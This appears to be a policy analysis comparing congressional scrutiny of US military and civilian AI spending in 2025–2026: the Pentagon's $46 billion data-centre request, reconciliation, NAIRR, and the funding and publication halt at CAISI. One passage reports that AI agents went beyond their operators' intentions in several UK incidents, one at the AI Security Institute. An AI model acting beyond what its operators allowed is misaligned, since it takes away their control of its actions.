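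In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to more than three million troops, civilian employees and contractors. It opened with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, published in February 2026, described the company's part as building on its pilot with the Pentagon's AI office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's model, Grok, joined on 31 August. Anthropic's Claude did not join, because the company and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on its use.

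GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June, and more than two million people used it in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Few military programmes reach so many people so quickly, and the July 2025 announcement had not mentioned a department-wide service. To learn its cost, a taxpayer would have to find several companies' licences across different agreements and accounts.

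Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. All three models have clearance for Impact Level 5, a category for sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance covers whether the system protects information, but not whether the model gives correct answers or behaves safely in a long task. OpenAI has also won a contract to supply models for classified operations, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Outsiders have even less chance of learning how the models perform in those operations.

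### Does defence get more committee time but less disclosure?

| Type of scrutiny | Military AI | Civilian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | A new authorisation act every year as well as appropriations; some briefings and budget papers are secret; no advance notice for prototype agreements of $500 million or less | Yearly appropriations, but often no yearly authorisation; few secret papers |
| Public | Detailed budget books for research; brief contract announcements; no public list of AI uses; limited rights to protest against other transaction agreements | Less detailed budget papers; a public list of uses and vendors, without prices; broader rights to protest |
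| Technical | Operational tests for major systems; senior review of most autonomous weapons; security clearance for software | Tests, impact assessment and independent review for high-impact uses, largely under the agency's own control |

Congress has more regular occasions to ask about military AI than about civilian AI. It is harder to establish whether members spend more time on it, because a defence authorisation act covers everything from shipyards to military pay, and the AI provisions may get only a few minutes.

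A hearing on 25 March 2025 fits both parts of the idea. According to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), a subcommittee first held a closed session with Cyber Command, DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office, whose officials could have described the government's own AI work. It then held an open session, with two senators listed as present. One hearing proves little about the usual pattern, and secrecy is easy to defend for cyber operations.

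The evidence on disclosure is stronger, but more mixed than Chomsky's claim suggests. Before the money is spent, the budget books often let an outsider learn more about a military research project than about a civilian one. Afterwards, outsiders can learn more about civilian projects, because civilian agencies have to disclose what they use AI for and whose product they bought, whereas the Pentagon can keep even a list of its AI activities secret.

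Secrecy alone does not explain that difference well. Staff can use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to fill in travel forms, and a public entry saying so would hardly help an enemy. A full list of harmless uses might still reveal how the armed forces work or which supplier an enemy should attack, but that is a better reason to withhold some entries, as civilian agencies already may, than to publish none. Public inattention may have made the blanket exemption easier to pass, though the rules themselves do not show that it did.

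Congress also depends on the Pentagon for much of its information. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, June 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports that legislators had requested. If the people who sign such a report have not worked through the figures themselves, they will give poorer answers to a committee's follow-up questions, even though a model may well write a clearer report than a tired official.

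## How did Congress treat the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build AI data centres and fill them with chips, and another $53.6 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. It wanted all of the money to come through a reconciliation bill, outside the yearly appropriations. Few voters had probably heard of the data centre plan, so if public inattention weakens control of spending, Congress should have approved the money easily. By late November neither chamber had approved it, and leading members of both parties had given up on the bill. But they had mostly argued about the bill's size and the procedure for passing it, so its failure is only weak evidence that Congress scrutinised the AI plans.

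### The request

The Trump administration published its defence budget on 3 April, with $1.15 trillion in discretionary spending and $350 billion in "mandatory" spending. "Mandatory" here means money Congress might add through reconciliation (Cushman, *Pentagon budget 2027*). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the Pentagon's share as $1.45 trillion, including the entire $350 billion.

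The Pentagon had also counted on reconciliation a year earlier, for $113.3 billion of a $961.6 billion budget, or about 12 percent, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). For 2027 the share would double to 24 percent. The 2027 reconciliation request included $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy, more than twice the amount for munitions.

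| Item | Request | Budget line | Public description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Three lines, the largest called "Major Equipment, OSD" | One paragraph that does not price any of the parts |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Five parts with an amount for each; more details are classified |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | One sentence about "disruptive capabilities"; details are classified |
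| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Alpha-1 Development Activities | Automation for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier programme for buying cheap drones, had $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much. About 98 percent of the request depended on reconciliation, but the remaining $1 billion or so in the ordinary budget would still more than quadruple the group's funding.

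The overview divides the group's reconciliation money into $16.9 billion for buying drones and other uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites, and $13.5 billion for supplying autonomous forces. Another $4.5 billion would pay for software that lets the machines work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training. All of the money is in a single research line for prototypes, although much of it would buy finished equipment. The Pentagon's procurement lines for missiles usually list quantities, but the drone line does not.

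Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026), a guide for contractors, put all the AI money in the request at $58.5 billion, so the $46 billion made up nearly four-fifths of it. The Pentagon was therefore asking for most of its named AI funding outside the appropriations process. According to the guide, the budget had fewer direct mentions of AI than those of earlier years, and it would cut funding for several projects of the Pentagon's AI office.

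### What would $46 billion buy?

Pentagon officials described the $46 billion in a paragraph of about 120 words. They argued that buying scattered clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, was inefficient and unaffordable. The money would instead pay for a central "backbone", regional computing centres at home and abroad, and computing equipment in containers for units in the field. It would also pay for some facilities that contractors own and operate, although officials otherwise promoted government ownership. The paragraph does not show how much each part would get.

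According to the line items at the end of the overview, $29.5 billion of the money would go to the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) for equipment. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, would get $12.3 billion for operations and $4.2 billion for equipment. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* points out that the $4.2 billion programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and no discretionary money in 2027.

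The justification books, which often describe a military project in detail, add little. The book for the $29.5 billion, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), calls the project the AI Arsenal. Officials planned to simultaneously build several hardened data centres that could handle secret intelligence, and to install a first fleet of GPUs and supercomputers. They did not say how many data centres or chips they wanted, where the buildings would go, what each would cost or who might build them.

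The cost table for the AI Arsenal contains only zeros because it covers the ordinary budget, and the $29.5 billion appears in a note underneath. Congress still gets no breakdown of that sum. By contrast, the office that checks the Pentagon's cost estimates, which is on the same budget line, split its $1.23 million request into $371,000 for computer equipment and licences and $859,000 for moving internet services. A programme that teaches small firms about cybersecurity reported that the firms had completed 1,257 training courses.

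The books do not show who would pay for the data centres later, either. The Pentagon planned to spend between $135 million and $438 million a year on the entire OSD equipment line from 2028 to 2031. That would hardly be enough to replace chips worth billions of dollars, although another account might cover them. DISA's $12.3 billion raises a similar question about later funding, because operating accounts normally pay for costs that recur every year.

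DISA's justification is also vague. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* quotes the agency as saying that the $4.2 billion would buy a "wide range of infrastructure" for AI systems and that the operating money would close "critical infrastructure capability gaps". Together, the two sums are more than two and a half times DISA's discretionary request of $6.2 billion.

Secrecy does not explain the lack of detail very well. Officials published amounts for the five parts of the partly classified drone programme, but not for the parts of an unclassified computing programme. Reconciliation does not explain it either. In the same $350 billion request, the Pentagon listed 685 Tomahawk missiles for $1.8 billion and the renovation of 12 family homes for $10.3 million. A taxpayer can learn far more from this request about missiles, Chomsky's own example, than about AI.

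The Pentagon may not have had a plan yet. The project's full title in the justification book is "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", which suggests that officials were still working out the strategy when they asked for the money. If so, more questions from Congress in April might not have produced many answers.

Because no locations are given for the AI Arsenal, local residents have no specific site to oppose. Naming the sites could make the project a local controversy, as happened with Sentinel, or lead members of Congress to compete for the construction jobs.

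### How reconciliation changes the checks

A defence appropriations bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the majority party has to win over some of the minority. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The two kinds of bill also differ in how closely Congress controls the money after the vote.

| | Yearly appropriations | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that write the defence part | Appropriations | Armed services |
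| Detail | Amounts for thousands of budget lines | Amounts for broader purposes, followed by a Pentagon spending plan |
| How long the money lasts | Usually one year for operations, two for research and three for equipment | Until September 2029 under the 2025 law |
| Conditions | Congress can forbid uses or hold back money until it gets a report | Senate rules exclude most provisions that are not mainly about the budget |
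| If Congress is late | A stopgap law normally continues existing programmes | A stopgap law does not extend the money |

In 2003 Congress made money for Total Information Awareness depend on a detailed report. It would be difficult to put a similar condition on AI money through reconciliation. While the Senate was preparing the 2025 law, its parliamentarian advised that the bill could not cut the Pentagon's money if the Pentagon submitted its spending plans late. Congress can still add conditions in a later authorisation or appropriations act, but by then the Pentagon may have signed the contracts.

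Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending reconciliation law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, provided $450 million for autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding, $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, and $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems. An outsider can understand the purpose of each amount, so a reconciliation law can describe AI spending more precisely than the Pentagon described the $46 billion.

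But officials had considerable freedom within these purposes. The law had a category for low-cost weapons, and the Pentagon's spending plan put $1.18 billion of this money in the OSD equipment line. The Department of War assigned $1.03 billion of it to a programme that holds an internal competition and gives each winning project between $10 million and $50 million. That programme had only $325.5 million from the ordinary 2026 budget, so reconciliation roughly quadrupled the money for projects that officials would choose later. Members of Congress had to approve the money without knowing what most of it would buy, though the competition may well pick better projects than they would.

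The Pentagon was also slow to use the money. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, it had committed only half of the law's defence money to contracts and other obligations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee said ordinary appropriations move faster. Some of the delay is understandable, since officials had until 2029 and had to set up new programmes, but it still weakens the argument that reconciliation gets technology to the armed forces sooner.

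A one-time payment makes more sense for data centres than for much of the $350 billion request, because buildings and a first set of chips need a large sum at the start, while missile factories need steady orders for years. The Senate committee objected most strongly to the Pentagon's plan to start multiyear munitions contracts with $43.4 billion of one-time money, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms". It accepted that one-time investments could supplement a sufficient yearly budget.

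### From the June warnings to the November draft

The appropriators responded within two months. On 9 June Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the defence appropriations subcommittee, and Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, warned that they doubted a reconciliation bill with defence money would pass (Insinna 2026, *'Not an option'*). Novelly (2026) pointed out in *'A terrible risk'* that Trump's plans for ships, munitions and the Golden Dome missile-defence system depended on such a bill.

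The cost of the war with Iran then competed with AI for funding. On 24 June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defence. Lackey (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request contained no dedicated money for AI software. The closest item was an undetailed $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Commands usually buy such software from the operating accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained those accounts. Lackey had an obvious interest in the funding, since his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the armed forces. He wanted Congress to create a clearly labelled budget line for AI software, which suggests that suppliers do not always want this spending to be hard to see.

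In July House Republicans tried a smaller reconciliation plan, with $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence. Sivak and Touchberry (2026) reported in *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* that defence hawks thought this was far too little. That amount was about a fifth of the Pentagon's request, and less than the request's technology and autonomy section alone.

By August, the House Appropriations Committee and both armed services committees had prepared their yearly bills, but the Senate appropriators had not. McDougall (2026) compared the bills in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* and found that lawmakers supported the White House's ambitions in some areas but objected to how the Pentagon wanted to spend the money. The authorisation bill was also where Congress could limit how the armed forces use AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027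 NDAA* (Field, 2026) discussed that bill in the context of a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

The House appropriators' bill, which came to about $1 trillion, gave DISA all the discretionary money it had requested. Federal Budget IQ reports that the bill also added $39.2 million for research. But DISA's $4.2 billion for AI equipment was not in its discretionary request, so the House committee could fund that request in full without providing any of the $4.2 billion or deciding whether the equipment plan was a good one.

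The Senate Appropriations Committee finished its bill last. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft dated 15 November, replaced more of the reconciliation money than the House bill did. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget and gave priority to Golden Dome, drones and munitions, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The bill's total nearly matched the White House's request for the same accounts, so other programmes probably had to shrink to make room.

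In its explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee listed "drone and counter-drone technology", shipbuilding and readiness among the main areas where it had added money, but it did not mention AI data centres. The list was not complete, and the bill may contain smaller amounts for them. But the Pentagon had requested $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy, and the committee moved only $69 billion into the bill for all purposes, so at least $33.5 billion of that request was left out. Since the $69 billion also covered munitions and Golden Dome, the real figure was probably much higher.

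In the same statement, the committee criticised the White House for splitting its defence request for the second year in a row. It argued that companies would not invest in new factories if orders depended on one-time payments, and that a stopgap law would not extend programmes funded this way. It acknowledged that the Pentagon had sent budget details to Congress slightly more promptly, but added several new reporting requirements.

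President Trump called for the $350 billion again on 12 November. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth regarded the sum as the minimum, while some Pentagon officials were already discussing a smaller budget with the committees. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reported that Senator John Thune, the Republican leader, was not sure his party had the votes. A week after Trump's appeal, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", but he thought a smaller one might cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

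On 21 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, told reporters, "We're out of time for reconciliation." He expected a final defence bill closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, and thought the new Congress would almost certainly have to pass it in 2027. His remarks appear in a Breaking Defense article reprinted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. Neither chamber had passed its appropriations bill, and the Pentagon was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December 2026. Because stopgap laws normally bar new programmes, the Pentagon could not use regular appropriations to start the AI Arsenal in the meantime.

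### Who heard about the $46 billion?

Most of the detailed reporting came from publications for contractors, officials and military enthusiasts. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* appeared on 22 May, about a month after the budget books. It called the mentions of the AI Arsenal brief and noted the opportunities for suppliers. When DefenseScoop asked about the timetable and the overall vision, a Pentagon official replied that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government. The article gives no dates for the data centres.

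Some general readers did see coverage of the $46 billion. The Indonesian news site VOI reported it in *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*, relying on a correspondent for the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. In the United States, CBS News covered the dispute over the $350 billion package as a whole.

These articles are only examples, and other newspapers may have mentioned the data centres in passing. But they fit the pattern in the polls, where people know more about the total than about what it buys. YouGov's July question about a larger defence budget left out the reconciliation money, which includes all of the $46 billion.

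### Voters or appropriators?

Voters may have helped stop the $350 billion, though not because of AI. Rainey reported that some lawmakers worried about the total cost, and that Senate Republicans had greatly reduced their plans for a reconciliation bill before the November elections. A larger defence budget was unpopular, and Democrats then won both chambers. Members who expected a difficult election had a reason to avoid an extra $350 billion for the Pentagon, even if none of their voters had heard of the AI Arsenal.

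The appropriators had their own reason to oppose reconciliation, which would have let the armed services committees write the defence part and provide money that the appropriations committees normally control. Partisanship cannot explain McConnell and Collins's opposition, because the president belonged to their own party. Their complaints about stopgap laws and slow spending were reasonable, and the evidence does not show whether these concerns or protecting their committee's powers mattered more to them.

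This explanation fits Rogers less well, because his committee would have gained influence from a reconciliation bill, yet he also concluded that it would not pass. The package had too few Republican votes, some members thought the smaller version was too small, and the war had created more urgent bills. The appropriators' resistance made the bill less likely to pass but was probably not enough to defeat it.

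Golden Dome is a useful comparison because it is far better known than the AI Arsenal. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that Senate appropriators cut the request and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. The AI Arsenal had the same problem with reconciliation, while the committee funded at least part of Golden Dome in the yearly budget. The AI money did no better than Golden Dome, although it should have if inattention had protected it.

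This counts against the simple version of the claim, that officials can get money for anything the public ignores. Congress can block spending that hardly any voter knows about if a committee has its own reasons to object. But the objections lawmakers made in public were about cost, procedure and the reliability of funding. They could make them without asking how many data centres the armed forces need or whether renting computing power would be cheaper, though committee staff may have asked those questions in private.

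The outcome also depended on a few votes. In 2025 the Senate passed the earlier reconciliation law by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. If Republicans had stayed as united in 2026, the $46 billion could have become law without any Democratic votes. The armed services committees would then have had to decide for themselves whether to ask the Pentagon for more than its 120 words.

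## Does civilian AI spending, including money for safety, meet more scrutiny?

Civilian AI money usually gets more questions than military AI money, because civilian agencies publish more about their plans and more people compete for the same funds. For example, scientists who wanted a computing service for universities had to produce a full report with costs, though the service would need only a small fraction of the Pentagon's $46 billion. Six years after Congress took up the idea, they have received very little money. But Congress has mostly asked how much to spend on civilian AI, and less often what the money achieves.

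### Computing power for universities and for the Pentagon

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers and students computing power, data and training that few universities can afford. In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a task force to plan it, and the group published its plan in the *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023). The task force wanted $750 million every two years for computing and other resources, and $55 million to $65 million a year for operations. Over six years that adds up to about $2.6 billion, the total reported by FedScoop, a news site on government technology. The task force based its estimate on recent prices, researchers' needs at the time and the growth it expected in the field, so a sceptical member of Congress could challenge each assumption.

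Congress never provided anything close to that sum. According to GovExec (2026), the NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it was due to expire two years later. The fiscal 2026 spending bill provided $30 million in new money, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written for a group that had lobbied for the funding. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run. That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the task force's lowest figure for operations.

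The CREATE AI Act would make the NAIRR permanent. Its sponsors cut the bill's cost by removing its funding, so the 2025 version relies on donations from companies and federal agencies, MeriTalk reported. The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, objected in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the NSF might have to take the cost from its other programmes. It also expected the bill to pass only as part of a larger package. In June 2026 the House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

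| | NAIRR | Pentagon AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Sum proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | $46 billion in one year |
| Published plan | A report with separate costs for resources and operations | One paragraph that does not price the parts |
| Treatment in Congress | Its own bill, approved 29–0 in committee | Part of a $350 billion package that neither chamber approved |
| New money for the fiscal year | $30 million for 2026 | None for 2027 by late November |

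The NAIRR has had a longer and more public examination than the Pentagon's plan. But the unanimous vote suggests that the bill stalled because few members thought it urgent, and hard questions probably had little to do with it. Congress passed the 2020 law that started the project as part of the yearly defence authorisation act, so even this civilian programme began in a military bill.

The wider science budget provides better evidence of close scrutiny. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a 14-page staff briefing prepared before a July 2026 hearing, separates a $17 million increase for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) into $16.053 million for new work and $0.947 million for adjustments. The White House wanted to cut the NSF by 54.7 percent. House appropriators had already voted 32–28 for a bill that would cut it by about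 20 percent, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

Defence appropriators have sometimes had much less information or time for questions. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 they complained of "insufficient budgetary information" about Golden Dome. At a later House hearing on the defence budget, only seven of the 13 subcommittee members present got their five minutes for questions, although the others could send theirs in writing, according to The Cipher Brief.

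Civilian science funding does not always go through the normal checks either. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which reviews the NSF's major awards, and as of early July he had not replaced any of them.

### Is safety money closely examined or just small?

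The main American body for testing frontier models is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but allowed only "up to" $10 million of that for the agency's testing centre, CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ.

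Almost everyone who spoke about the budget thought it was too small. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In March the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, asked Congress for more money in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026). The next month 26 campaign groups, universities and companies made a similar request to House appropriators in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The White House itself asked for $27 million for 2027.

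At the June committee meeting, Obernolte presented a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. He called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The committee then approved the bill unanimously. The discussion resembles Aberbach's "general advocacy context", in that members asked how large the centre should be but deferred the question of what it would have to do to justify either sum.

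Meanwhile, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House had tightened its control of the centre as concern about national security grew, according to a footnote in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The centre had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, but then stopped publishing. The administration's budget request had set aside $5 million for work including "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The briefing for the July hearing repeated this figure without mentioning that publication had stopped, although the witness, Kratsios, was one of the two officials who had begun helping to manage the centre.

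Some members of Congress noticed that the centre had stopped publishing. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to let it publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, dates the questions from Congress to August. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November the centre was still not publishing and had lost two directors in a year, one within days of his appointment.

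Members of Congress could therefore trace the centre's budget almost to the dollar and still be unable to find out what its tests had shown. A civilian budget did little to limit the White House's discretion. The news coverage may yet change this, but the centre's budget was so small that threatening to cut it would put little pressure on the White House.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times as much money. The British science department planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, to 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million for those four years came from a multi-year spending review, as described in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

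Public concern about AI then grew. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that at least one had come from the institute itself. Seven weeks later the government promised the institute another £120 million, an increase of half over its four-year plan, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the money to these incidents and the public's concern. Attention seems to have helped the institute get more money, even though it had to explain a safety incident of its own.

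### Testing paid for by the Pentagon

The Pentagon also pays for research on making AI reliable, but the total is hard to find because the money is spread across many programmes. In 2018 DARPA announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for AI research, which included work on making systems more robust and their decisions easier to explain. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme funded research on defences against inputs designed to fool a model, and its later AI Quantified programme funds research on mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. If just a tenth of the 2018 campaign went to such work over five years, it would have come to $40 million a year, four times CAISI's budget.

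DARPA's budget books normally describe each unclassified programme and give its yearly cost, so outsiders can follow this research fairly well. They know less about how the Pentagon tests the models it buys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, which would include general chatbots.

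The department has also cut its testing. The $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save at the operational test office is 30 times CAISI's yearly budget, though the office also tests ships, aircraft and missiles. Military testing was set back by a budget cut and civilian testing by a halt to publication, both within about a year, so being civilian gave no obvious protection.

### Secure Enclave

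The Secure Enclave programme, which pays Intel to make advanced chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, is a rare case in which funding for the same item moved from a military to a civilian budget. The original plan was for the Pentagon to provide $2.5 billion and the Commerce Department $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon pulls out of Intel's $3.5 billion CHIPS Act grant*. The Pentagon withdrew its share in February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, and lawmakers then made Commerce responsible for the full $3.5 billion.

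In March, a large spending bill funded Secure Enclave, a military chip programme, with money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories and had not mentioned the programme. The Commerce Department objected to losing control of almost 10 percent of its manufacturing grants, according to an opinion article in Defense News (2024). The article called the transfer surreptitious and noted that defence inspectors had certified commercial chip suppliers since 2004, which raised the question of whether the armed forces needed a dedicated plant.

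Other chipmakers also had reason to care. The American Prospect (2024), a left-leaning magazine, pointed out that companies had already asked Commerce for twice the money available, so a larger package for Intel could leave less for the others. Tom's Hardware reported that people in Washington debated whether the armed forces should rely so heavily on one company.

Most of these critics were good "fire alarms" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense because they had a stake in the decision: Commerce was losing grant money, and Intel's competitors might lose factories. The chips were no easier for voters to understand in the Commerce budget than in the Pentagon's. Moving the cost to a fund with many applicants gave more organisations a reason to examine it, which supports the lobbying explanation better than the one about public attention.

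The programme went ahead despite the objections. MeriTalk reported that Intel won an award of up to $3 billion, with the Pentagon overseeing the work in partnership with the Commerce Department. The armed forces thus kept most of the control over the project. Because civilian money paid for it, a total of military AI and chip spending based on the defence budget alone will omit it.

### A backstop and a base

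On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. Investors and politicians took this to mean that taxpayers would cover the loans if the company could not repay them. Friar withdrew the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

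No agency had proposed a guarantee, and nobody had estimated what one would cost. The Pentagon's request five months later would give the industry a large and reliable customer, yet it caused no comparable outcry. This is probably the best recent example of the contrast Chomsky described, in which business can receive public money through a military order with much less fuss than through an open subsidy.

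The two cases also differ in other ways. OpenAI is famous, "bailout" reminds people of the banks in 2008, and a guarantee would have left taxpayers with the losses, whereas the Pentagon would at least receive computers. The public also reacted too quickly to have examined the idea in much depth. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and servers. That could also cost taxpayers a great deal, but a tax credit is less likely to anger people than a bailout.

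Data centres attract attention more steadily because they affect the people who live near them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre called Project Blue into the city, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer then continued with the project outside the city limits.

Two months later the Air Force offered private companies about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Davis-Monthan in Tucson, for AI data centres. In an executive order of July 2025, the president had told the Pentagon to look for such sites and lease them. The data centres would not necessarily serve the armed forces.

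A developer building on a military base could avoid much of the local review. City and county zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land, and a council would struggle to apply them to a tenant there. The Air Force would still have to consider the environmental effects before signing a lease, and state regulators would usually have a say over the power supply. But residents would lose the council vote, which is the easiest of these decisions for them to influence.

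Putting a data centre on a military base would not remove opponents' reasons to object, because it would still need power and water, their main worries in the Quinnipiac poll. Residents of Reading protested in 1969 even though the Sentinel missiles they opposed were a federal defence project. A commercial data centre on military land should be harder to defend on national security grounds than Sentinel was, especially if it mostly serves civilian customers.

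Local anger does not always lead to questions in Congress, even about civilian data centres. At the June committee meeting, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to offer an amendment to have NIST study how data centres' use of energy and water affects nearby communities, which was already one of the most salient issues in AI policy. She said the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered the amendment, so she did not. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

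### Could the defence budget pay for safety research?

If large sums for AI pass through the defence budget with few questions, people who want more safety research might reasonably seek funding there, as breast cancer campaigners did in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even at the highest estimates, the first year would take less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's $46 billion request.

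The armed forces also have a strong motive to pay for AI testing, because a commander who relies on a faulty model may kill the wrong people, which is usually more serious than a civilian chatbot's mistake. The Federation's memo on benchmarking identifies the Pentagon's fast purchasing platforms, such as Tradewinds, as an opportunity to make companies test their models before a sale. If the Pentagon insisted on good tests, its suppliers might use them for their civilian products too.

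The first argument against is that other developers, universities and the public can use a safety finding only if they can read it. CAISI's experience suggests that publication can easily stop once officials treat the findings as a security matter. Budd also argued that publishing the centre's evaluations would help America keep its competitive edge. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain funds and lose independence at the same time.

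Military and civilian safety also overlap only partly. The Pentagon has good reason to study whether an enemy can deceive a targeting system or steal a model, but less reason to study whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a teenager. DARPA's history is another reason for caution. Heilmeier cut speech research in the 1970s when it missed his targets, and safety research often produces results late or finds problems with a product that officials want to buy.

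The British government has used the appeal of security without drawing on the defence budget. In February 2025 it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and it announced the extra £120 million alongside money for cyber defence and a biosecurity laboratory. The institute still belongs to a civilian department, which publishes its budget. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar approach for CAISI, which would get secure computing facilities and a direct line to the National Security Council but stay in the Commerce Department. The centre might then attract some of the money that Congress readily gives to defence, though being in Commerce did not ensure that it kept publishing in 2026.

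## What changes when military AI becomes a public controversy?

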